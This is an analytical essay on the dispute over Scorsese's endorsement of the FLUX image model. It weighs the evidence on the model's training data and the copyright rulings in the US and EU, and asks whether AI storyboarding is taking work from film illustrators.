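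The fullest account is Black Forest Labs' *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which EU law required for FLUX 3. The company reports using more than a billion images. It says it has agreements with rightsholders or their representatives for some of its images, video and audio. It also obtained private datasets from other, unnamed third parties under confidential agreements. It says that neither it nor anyone acting for it used crawlers, the programs that scrape websites.

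That answer doesn't rule out the guild's charge, because a company can buy or download a collection that somebody else scraped. The company also says in the summary that it consults a US government list of notorious piracy markets when deciding whether to exclude data from certain websites, which suggests that some of its data came from websites.

FLUX 3 came out after Scorsese's endorsement, so its summary can't establish what FLUX.2 was trained on. But the company trained FLUX 3 partly on pictures generated by FLUX.1 and FLUX.2, so FLUX 3 may have inherited some of what those models had learned from artists.

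Trinity College Dublin's AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) grades these summaries. Its *GPAI Training Transparency* gives FLUX 3 a B for transparency and a C for usefulness, compared with Midjourney's D and D+. The lab's detailed evaluation of the Black Forest Labs summary gives only 36% for completeness to the part on private datasets, which an illustrator would most need to find out whether her work was included.

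The company almost certainly trained FLUX on copyrighted pictures. Some owners appear to have agreed, at least for FLUX 3. It is not known whether the others did, or whether the training data includes work by any guild member.

### The history of Stable Diffusion

The guild's suspicion has a solid basis in the founders' earlier work on Stable Diffusion. Developers trained that model on data from LAION, a German nonprofit that published the web addresses of billions of images and their accompanying text. LAION had gathered these from a public crawl of the web without asking the artists.

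LAION's lists were public, so artists could search them, and many found their own pictures. This openness also helped them sue. The law firm Slaughter and May's *Just in time* observes that developers have since become more reluctant to disclose their data. Avoiding lawsuits would be an obvious reason.

Black Forest Labs says it started collecting data in about 2024, and it released FLUX.1 in August 2024. It couldn't have commissioned a huge collection of new pictures in a few months, so it must have relied mostly on existing ones.

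But none of this proves that FLUX's data came from LAION or from scraping. A company can get existing pictures legitimately, for example by licensing a stock photo library. FLUX is also a new model, and the company trained at least its image compressor from scratch. The founders' history is still a good reason to ask where the pictures came from.

### What American courts have decided

In the United States, the legal dispute is mainly about fair use, which allows some copying without permission. Courts consider the purpose of the copying, the kind of work copied, how much of it the defendant took, and the effect on the market for the original. Williams (2026) reported on 5 November in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* that the courts still hadn't settled whether AI companies may train on copyrighted work.

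Two rulings from June 2025 favor the companies. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup found that training a language model on books was fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies wasn't. Willkie's *Fair Use or Foul Play* (2026) quotes him calling such piracy "inherently, irredeemably infringing." Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer.

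According to Fenwick's *Two Federal Courts Rule That Reproduction of Books to Train LLMs*, the judges disagreed about whether an author suffers relevant harm when AI floods the market with competing works that don't copy hers. Alsup rejected the idea. Chhabria accepted it in principle, but Meta won because the plaintiffs hadn't shown such harm. Illustrators might do better under Chhabria's approach, since Black Forest Labs recommends its models for the work they sell. But they would need evidence of lost sales, and so far the approach is one judge's view.

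Anthropic later settled for $1.5 billion. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) calls the settlement a benchmark for companies that train on unlicensed material. That is misleading, because Alsup had already ruled that the training was fair use. Anthropic still faced liability for keeping a pirated library, and nobody has shown that Black Forest Labs kept one.

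A higher court has since issued a ruling that favors the artists' side. On 29 September 2026, the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit rejected the fair use defense of Ross, which had trained a legal research tool on material from its competitor Thomson Reuters, according to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026). Mills reads the ruling as excluding fair use wherever a market for licenses exists or is emerging. If that is right, artists have a strong new argument, because agencies already license pictures for AI training. But Ross's tool found existing passages in court opinions and didn't generate new works, so a court could easily treat an image model differently. The ruling also binds courts in only a few eastern states, while the main suits over image models are in California.

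The next important decision may come from New York, where authors and news publishers are suing OpenAI. CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, argues in *AI and Copyrights* (2026) that training on copyrighted material is fair use. In a brief for the other side, Copyright Alliance (2026) argues that training doesn't serve a transformative purpose, meaning one different from that of the originals, and that unlicensed copying damages a real licensing market. The US Copyright Office concluded in May 2025 that some training may be fair use and some may not, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026).

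### The suits over image models

The closest case to the guild's complaint is *Andersen v. Stability AI*, in which artists are suing Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway. The *Joint Case Management Statement* (2026) lists eight artists as plaintiffs, including Karla Ortiz, who also criticized Scorsese's endorsement.

In August 2024, Judge William Orrick let the artists' main copyright claims proceed. One theory was that a trained model contains their works, so distributing the model amounts to distributing copies. Orrick found this plausible but noted that it depended on whether the model really did contain the works in some form, according to JIPEL, a law journal at New York University. He left that question for later. PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) gives 29 September 2027 as the new date for the hearing that could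 decide it. There is no trial date.

Black Forest Labs isn't a defendant, so the outcome won't bind it. But it also lets people download versions of FLUX, so if Orrick finds that Stable Diffusion contains copies of the artists' paintings, other artists could bring the same claim over FLUX, provided they could show their paintings were in its training data.

The photo agency Getty Images has sued Stability AI in the United States and Britain. In the American case, it accuses the company of copying more than 12 million photographs. A judge let most of its claims go ahead in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getty’s AI Copyright Suit Survives Stability’s Bid for Dismissal* (2026). Those allegations would amount to a violation if true, but the court hasn't yet decided whether they are. In the British case, the High Court ruled in November 2025 that Stability's model, Stable Diffusion,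 was not itself an infringing copy because it didn't store Getty's photographs. Getty had dropped its claim about the training because it couldn't show that any had taken place in Britain.

Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. are suing Midjourney over pictures of their characters. The court in this case also hadn't ruled on fair use by the summer of 2026, when the two sides were arguing over evidence. *Midjourney strikes back* (Grant, 2026) reports that Midjourney wanted the studios to reveal how they use AI themselves. In June, a magistrate judge ordered the studios to hand over some of this material but found the company's broader requests irrelevant or protected, according to Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use*. A victory for the studios could encourage a similar suit over FLUX if FLUX generated recognizable characters. It would do less for the illustrators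 who designed those characters, since the studios normally own the rights.

Companies that make image models have also argued that their products take nothing the law protects. EVOX, which licenses car photographs, sued several of them over about 104,000 pictures. In October 2026, Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt replied that the training was fair use and that the outputs copied only a photographic "look," according to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026). If the court agrees about the outputs, it must still decide whether the companies could copy the photographs for training.

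### What European rules require

EU law comes closer to addressing the guild's concern with consent, but it requires artists to opt out. A 2019 directive allows companies to copy works for automated analysis if they have lawful access to them and the copyright owner hasn't reserved the right. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to respect these reservations. The illustrator's silence may therefore count as permission. If she had put a machine-readable reservation on her website, a company that copied her paintings anyway couldn't rely on the directive's exception.

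The FLUX 3 summary gives little detail about how opt-outs worked in practice. Asked which opt-outs it had respected, Black Forest Labs replied that its suppliers "implement a variety of measures to comply with applicable laws." An illustrator can't tell from this reply whether anyone checked her site for an opt-out.

EU law has required these summaries since 2 August 2025, partly to show what copyrighted data developers used, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*. FLUX.2 came out that November, but AIAL lists four versions of it among the models for which it couldn't find a summary. AIAL calls its list preliminary, and it says in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that even published summaries are very hard to find. If no summary exists, Black Forest Labs has probably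 breached a transparency rule, but that wouldn't show that it had infringed copyright.

European courts disagree, as American courts do. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI because its models had memorized song lyrics, which the court treated as copying. The High Court in London has taken a conflicting approach, but the German ruling is arguably more relevant to FLUX's developer, which is based in Freiburg. However, the Munich case concerned lyrics that the models could repeat almost word for word, and no court has found that FLUX can reproduce a painting that closely.

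### If the training was lawful

A company can treat artists badly without breaking the law. The best defense of Black Forest Labs is that a model learns much as people do. The illustrator learned to paint snow partly by studying other painters, without asking or paying all of them. If FLUX learned from her picture only that snow settles on roofs, Black Forest Labs took nothing that belonged to her. And if every developer had to license a billion images, only the richest companies could afford to build such models.

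The comparison with a human student is weaker than it looks. A student who learns from the illustrator becomes one more competitor after years of practice, while FLUX can serve thousands of productions at once, and its makers sell it for concept art. The illustrator put her paintings online so people would look at them and hire her. A company that uses them to build a substitute for her defeats that purpose, even if it keeps no copies of the paintings.

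Her profession isn't entirely consistent on this, since production designers have long pinned other people's photographs to their walls without asking. But a pinned photograph helps one crew plan one film, and the crew still has to hire someone to paint the result.

The argument about cost is also open to doubt. Bria, a competitor, says that it trained its image model only on licensed data and that the model performs about as well as FLUX, according to PetaPixel's *Ethical AI Image Generator Bria Releases Next-Gen Model* (2025). Bria has an interest in saying so because it sells licensed AI. Still, AIAL gave two of Bria's models an A+ for the usefulness of their training summaries, so developers can at least be much clearer than Black Forest Labs about where their data came from.

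The guild asked for consent, credit and compensation. Credit would be the hardest to provide, because nobody can tell which of a billion pictures a church tower in a generated frame came from, so the company could at most publish a list of its sources.

Payment might disappoint the artists. If Black Forest Labs had spent all $300 million from its 2025 funding round on licensing a billion images, it could have paid 30 cents for each, or $18 to the illustrator for her 60 paintings. She could demand more, but a company choosing among a billion images doesn't need hers in particular.

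Consent is therefore the most important of the guild's demands. An artist who can refuse doesn't have to help build a tool that competes with her, however much she is offered. If Black Forest Labs used artists' portfolios without asking, it wronged those artists, even if a court eventually rules that this was fair use. But "stolen" is too strong on the present evidence, because nobody has shown whose work the company used or that using it was illegal.

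### What a user or endorser owes

A director who uses FLUX to plan a scene runs little legal risk unless the result closely resembles an existing work. A recent case about book covers gives some idea of how courts might rule. In July 2026, a New York judge dismissed a freelance artist's claim that the publisher Hachette had used AI to adapt his art, because he hadn't shown that the covers were substantially similar to it, according to Law360's *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now*. An artist is even less likely to sue over a storyboard that never leaves the production office.

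The user has one direct responsibility, for the pictures they upload. Black Forest Labs' *Privacy Policy* (2026) allows the company to train its models on prompts and uploaded images unless the user objects by email. Business customers may have different terms. If a director uploaded the illustrator's village street as a reference, he could be giving it to the company as training data without her knowledge. He should ask her first, or at least opt out.

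It would be harsh to blame every user for how the company trained the model. Many illustrators need Photoshop, which includes FLUX, and they can't investigate what data was used to train each feature.

It is reasonable to expect more of an endorser, who encourages other people to use the tool and lends it his credibility. His responsibility is more moral than legal. The studios suing Midjourney argue that a company can be liable for "intentionally promoting infringement," according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. Scorsese promoted a way of making storyboards but didn't encourage anyone to copy a protected picture.

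But Scorsese had been an adviser since 2025, so he had months to ask where the training images came from and whether the artists had agreed. He may have asked in private. If he did and was satisfied with the answers, he could have said so in his statement, answering part of the guild's complaint in advance. If the company refused to tell him, he could have declined to appear in the video. He could still ask the company to publish a training summary for FLUX.2, the model he recommended.

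## Displacement: does AI storyboarding take artists' jobs?

In a post that Mouriquand quotes, the concept artist Karla Ortiz accused Scorsese of throwing every storyboard artist he had worked with "under the bus." She wrote that he "demolishes their livelihoods" with models probably trained on their own work.

Ortiz's charge is odd if taken literally, because Scorsese has seldom hired storyboard artists and few of them can have relied on him for a living. It is more plausible as a claim about other directors, whom artists do rely on and who might follow his example. On this reading, the charge is that FLUX can do work that productions pay artists for, that productions using it will pay artists less, and that Scorsese encouraged them to use it.

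Ortiz's charge is best read as a prediction. She wrote as if the damage were already happening, but this was within days of the announcement, before many people could have lost work because of it.

### From a lost task to a shrinking occupation

AI can take over part of an artist's work without eliminating the job. If FLUX fills in the backgrounds while a storyboard artist works on the camera angles, the artist loses a task but may be paid for just as many days. The artist loses paid days if the production books four weeks instead of eight, and loses the job if it books nobody. The occupation shrinks only if so many productions make these cuts that fewer people can make a living from storyboards.

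A reader commenting on Lindsay's report argued that taking storyboards away from the art department "is hardly going to extinguish Art Direction." That is true, since art directors do much more than storyboards, but it doesn't help storyboard artists.

Storyboarding work lost to AI is hard to count. Storyboard artists commonly move from film to film, so a production that uses FLUX instead of hiring one may not have to dismiss anybody, and the artist who would have been hired may never learn of the job.

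### A film with 40 storyboard days

Suppose a film has budgeted for 40 days of a storyboard artist's time. The artist draws 10 boards a day, or 400 in all. With FLUX, each board takes half as long. The number of paid days is then

*D* = 40 × *b* × *s* × ½

where *b* is the number of boards compared with the original plan and *s* is the share that the artist makes.

| Case | Boards the artist makes | Paid days | What the case assumes |
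|---|---|---|---|
| The number of boards stays the same | 400 | 20 | The production keeps all the savings |
| The number of boards doubles | 800 | 40 | The director wants the extra boards and the producer pays for them |
| The director makes half the boards alone | 200 | 10 | The total stays at 400 and the artist also uses FLUX |

In the last case, the artist would be paid for 20 days if they drew the remaining 200 boards by hand, or if the total doubled to 800 and the director made half of them.

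All of this assumes that FLUX halves the time, which neither Scorsese nor Black Forest Labs has shown. Rewording prompts and correcting mistakes also take time. If FLUX saved only a quarter of the artist's time, the original 400 boards would take 30 days.

The artist avoids any loss only if the production orders twice as many boards. On some films, a director who can afford storyboards only for the action scenes might start ordering them for conversations too. But a film has a limited number of shots, and most producers would probably keep at least part of the savings.

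The 20 lost days could also affect several artists or only one. If the production had planned to hire two artists for 20 days each, it could hire each for 10 days, or hire one for the full 20 and not hire the other.

James Cameron has said that doubling the speed of effects work is "not about laying off half the staff," according to Mouriquand, because artists could move on to other things. But if artists finish shots twice as fast, the industry needs about twice as many shots to keep all of them busy, and American film production has been shrinking lately.

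### The guild's lost members

The Art Directors Guild had 3,492 members in 2022 and 2,966 in 2025, according to Sances. That is a loss of about 15%. Sances mentions both the industry's contraction and fears about AI, but doesn't try to separate their effects.

The lower figure appears to come from the guild's filings with the US Labor Department. The higher figure, 3,492, is harder to date because it also appears in Cause IQ's *Art Directors Guild Local 800*, which summarizes the guild's tax return for the year ending in December 2023. If the guild still had that many members then, it lost all 526 members over the next two years. But the guild may have copied an old number into the return.

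Neither figure says anything about storyboard artists in particular, and any of the guild's other crafts could account for the decline.

The whole industry shrank about twice as much. Monthly figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Picture this* (2026) average about 280,000 American jobs in film and video production in 2022 and 193,000 in 2025, a fall of 31%. A downturn that large could easily explain the guild's losses even without AI. The comparison isn't exact, because people can stay in the union while out of work. The guild's members may therefore have lost more work than the 15% suggests.

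The timing of the job losses also suggests that AI wasn't the main cause. Employment peaked at 289,100 in October 2022, after a production boom, and had fallen to 233,400 by January 2023. That drop was more than half of the total decline to February 2026, and it happened before the writers' strike began in May 2023. Stable Diffusion had been public for only months, which is very little time for a new image model to put tens of thousands of people out of work.

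The strikes then pushed employment down further. It recovered to 232,800 in February 2024, but two years later it had fallen to a preliminary 185,200. The Bureau of Labor Statistics says the strikes contributed to the long decline, but the strikes ended in 2023, so they can't directly account for jobs that productions restored and later cut.

Studios were also making fewer films and series, and some work was leaving California for places with better tax incentives. A series that moved from Los Angeles to Georgia could reduce the guild's membership without reducing the national employment total, while one that moved to Britain would reduce both. AI could also have contributed to this later decline, but the employment figures can't show how much.

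The guild's decline was evidently part of a wider one, with other film workers also leaving unions or losing union jobs. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, union members made up 17.3% of employees in film and sound recording in 2022 and 11% in 2025. The estimates vary from year to year, with a low of 8.4% in 2024, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

A better test would compare how many days illustrators worked on similar films before and after the productions adopted AI. Employers already report union members' hours to the industry's pension and health plans, so the guild might be able to get much of the information it needs.

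### The 2024 forecast

When Kaye reported on the guild's attack on Scorsese, he supported its fears with a January 2024 study in which CVL Economics, a consulting firm, surveyed 300 entertainment executives. The Animation Guild and the Concept Art Association were among the groups that commissioned the study, according to Animation Magazine's *Animation Guild Co-Commissioned Study on AI Jobs Impact "Demands Urgent Attention"* (2024). These groups had an interest in drawing attention to the threat, but the executives surveyed were the kind of people who decide whom to hire.

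The study forecast that AI would lead employers to consolidate, replace or eliminate about 21.4% of American film, television and animation jobs by 2026. The forecast seems accurate at first sight, since film and video production lost about 20% of its jobs between January 2024 and February 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

But the forecast was about jobs affected by AI, while the employment figures include losses for every reason. A consolidated job may also survive with different duties. If a studio merges a storyboard artist's job with a concept artist's and keeps both people half-time, the forecast could count both jobs as affected, while the official figures might show no loss. So the similar percentages are mostly a coincidence, and the forecast remains unproven even though its deadline has almost passed.

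The executives' expectations about the technology were better founded. Almost half thought AI would be good at making 3D objects and designing realistic sound within three years, according to The Animation Guild. FLUX 3 already generates sound along with its video.

The executives were less worried about storyboards. Only 15% named storyboard artists, illustrators and animators among the workers AI would displace by 2026, while about a third named 3D modelers, according to Creative Bloq. But they also ranked character and environment design among the most vulnerable kinds of work, with concept art close behind. The medieval town in Scorsese's video was environment design, whatever he called it, so even by this forecast, his example showed work more at risk than rough storyboarding.

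### What artists report

Artists were much more worried than the executives. In a March 2024 survey of Animation Guild members, 61% of respondents were "extremely concerned" that generative AI would harm their job prospects, according to Animation Magazine. The figure doesn't show how many had lost work, and worried members may have been more likely to respond.

The most direct evidence for what Ortiz described is a 2025 report by Luminate, an entertainment data company, which found that concept artists had "already experienced falloffs in work traceable to image generators," according to Animation Magazine. The magazine gives no figure for the lost work and doesn't explain how Luminate traced it to AI. Animation studios also work differently from live-action productions, where a director like Scorsese plans shots for actors and a camera.

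The report's most alarming number is unreliable. Animation Magazine says that 55% of animation experts expected AI to have a major impact on concept and storyboard artists within two years. Cartoon Brew attributes what seems to be the same 55% to a 2024 HarrisX poll of entertainment workers, and says it was about animators. One of them probably misread the result, which is another forecast in either case.

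Luminate also found that the big studios and effects companies were testing AI but mostly restricting it on client projects because of copyright and other legal risks. *The Limits of Disruption*, a paper on visual effects work, likewise describes major studios as experimenting. If big companies are restricting AI this way, the lost work may have come largely from smaller clients, or from pitches and early development, where lawyers look less closely. Storyboards and concept art are tempting places for a cautious studio to use AI because audiences never see them. The legal doubts about FLUX may be protecting some artists' jobs for now, but a court ruling in favor of AI companies could end that.

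### What the labor statistics show

Makridis, a researcher at the polling company Gallup, reaches a much calmer conclusion in *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*. The article summarizes a study that compared artistic occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could do or assist with. Composers and music directors scored about 0.70, special effects artists and animators 0.54, art directors about 0.50, and dancers only 0.04. If AI were taking artists' work, the occupations with high scores should have done worse than those with low scores.

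Official wage data from 2017 to 2024 showed no clear difference between occupations more and less exposed to AI. In a separate census survey, which also covers freelancers, artists in exposed occupations earned slightly more in 2023, though the gain faded in 2024. Their total hours rose from 2022 onward. Some exposed occupations had modestly weaker job growth in 2023.

This is good evidence against a general collapse in artists' incomes by 2024, but much weaker evidence about storyboard artists. The scores measure exposure to language models, which mainly produce text, while storyboard artists compete with models that generate images. Makridis gives no separate results for storyboard artists, and there are so few of them that they could lose half their work without visibly affecting the figures for all artists.

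Average earnings can also hide displacement, because if the artists with the least work take other jobs, the average for those who remain may go up. And the data end in 2024, the year before FLUX.2 came out.

The official outlook for art directors is even less useful here because it covers art directors in all industries, including those who design magazines and advertisements. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Art Directors* projects 4% growth from 2024 to 2034, but it counts 135,000 art directors, about 45 times the guild's membership.

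The evidence doesn't support the claim that AI had demolished storyboard artists' livelihoods by the time Ortiz wrote. The evidence is consistent with some of them losing work, and concept artists have probably already lost some work.

### Artists who use AI themselves

Many artists already use generative AI. Makridis reports that about one in four people in artistic occupations use AI frequently, compared with one in five workers generally, and that artists are more likely than others to use it to come up with ideas. *Dream Machine* (Woodbridge and O'Hare, 2026) cites a 2025 Adobe survey of 16,000 creators in eight countries, in which 86% said they used generative AI. Adobe sells AI tools, so it has an interest in a high number, and "creators" is a broader group than professional artists. The 86% could also include people who tried a tool once but don't use it frequently.

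Some artists may use AI because they feel they have no choice, so its widespread use doesn't prove that artists welcome it. Hyperallergic's *In a New Documentary, Artists Get Candid About AI* describes a film based on a survey of more than 2,000 American arts graduates. Some people in the film embrace AI as a tool. But a motion graphics designer is certain that he will lose his job, and another artist recalls being told to "get over it" when she hesitated to use AI.

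A client asked one of the artists in the documentary to recreate an AI-generated picture in her own style. She still had a job, but the client had already used AI to decide what the picture should show, which might otherwise have been part of her work. A storyboard artist asked to tidy up a director's FLUX frames would be in much the same position.

Using FLUX may help an individual artist stay employed, because a producer who wants AI storyboards will prefer someone who can make them well, but it may not protect the artist's income. The artist in the hypothetical film uses FLUX in every case in the table, yet loses half the paid days if the number of boards stays the same.

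An artist paid the old price per board would instead earn the same for the 400 boards in half the time, and could take another job in the remaining 20 days. But clients who knew the work was faster would soon ask for a lower price, and the artist would still have to find that other job.

### A director who always drew his own

The best reply to Ortiz is that Scorsese can't displace artists he wasn't going to hire. The A.V. Club joked that he would put "at least one Martin Scorsese out of a job" if he let AI do his storyboards.

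The reply is largely right about storyboards for Scorsese's own films. If he would have drawn 100 boards himself and now makes them with FLUX, no storyboard artist loses work. The reply is less convincing for concept art, which his pencil drawings never replaced. An illustrator who would have painted a town might get less work if the production already has a convincing picture of it. There is no report that this has happened on any of his films.

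The reply that Scorsese draws his own storyboards fails for other productions. Suppose 20 directors take his advice. Five have always drawn their own storyboards, and another five could never afford an artist, so nobody loses storyboard work on those ten films. The other ten would each have hired an artist for 40 days and now need one for 20. Together they cut 200 paid days, or 40 working weeks for one person.

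Scorsese's main argument for FLUX was that time costs money in pre-production. When he draws the storyboards himself, the tool mostly saves his own time. On a film that employs a storyboard artist, much of the saving comes from the artist's pay. He didn't mention this difference when he recommended the tool, so Ortiz had good reason to think he had overlooked the people most likely to lose income.

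Scorsese would be responsible for only part of those 200 days, since some of the directors would have tried AI anyway and their producers decide how to spend the savings. AI could also create work. Sances suggests that cheaper and faster pre-production could keep more projects viable in California. If one of the five directors who couldn't afford an artist got a film made by showing FLUX frames to a financier, the film would need an art department. Ten people working for eight weeks would be 400 paid days, twice what the storyboard artists had lost.

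But most of that work would go to set designers, scenic artists and other people who build the film's world. A storyboard artist couldn't easily switch to painting plywood to look like marble, and the new film's producers might not hire a storyboard artist at all, since they would already have used FLUX to plan the shots.
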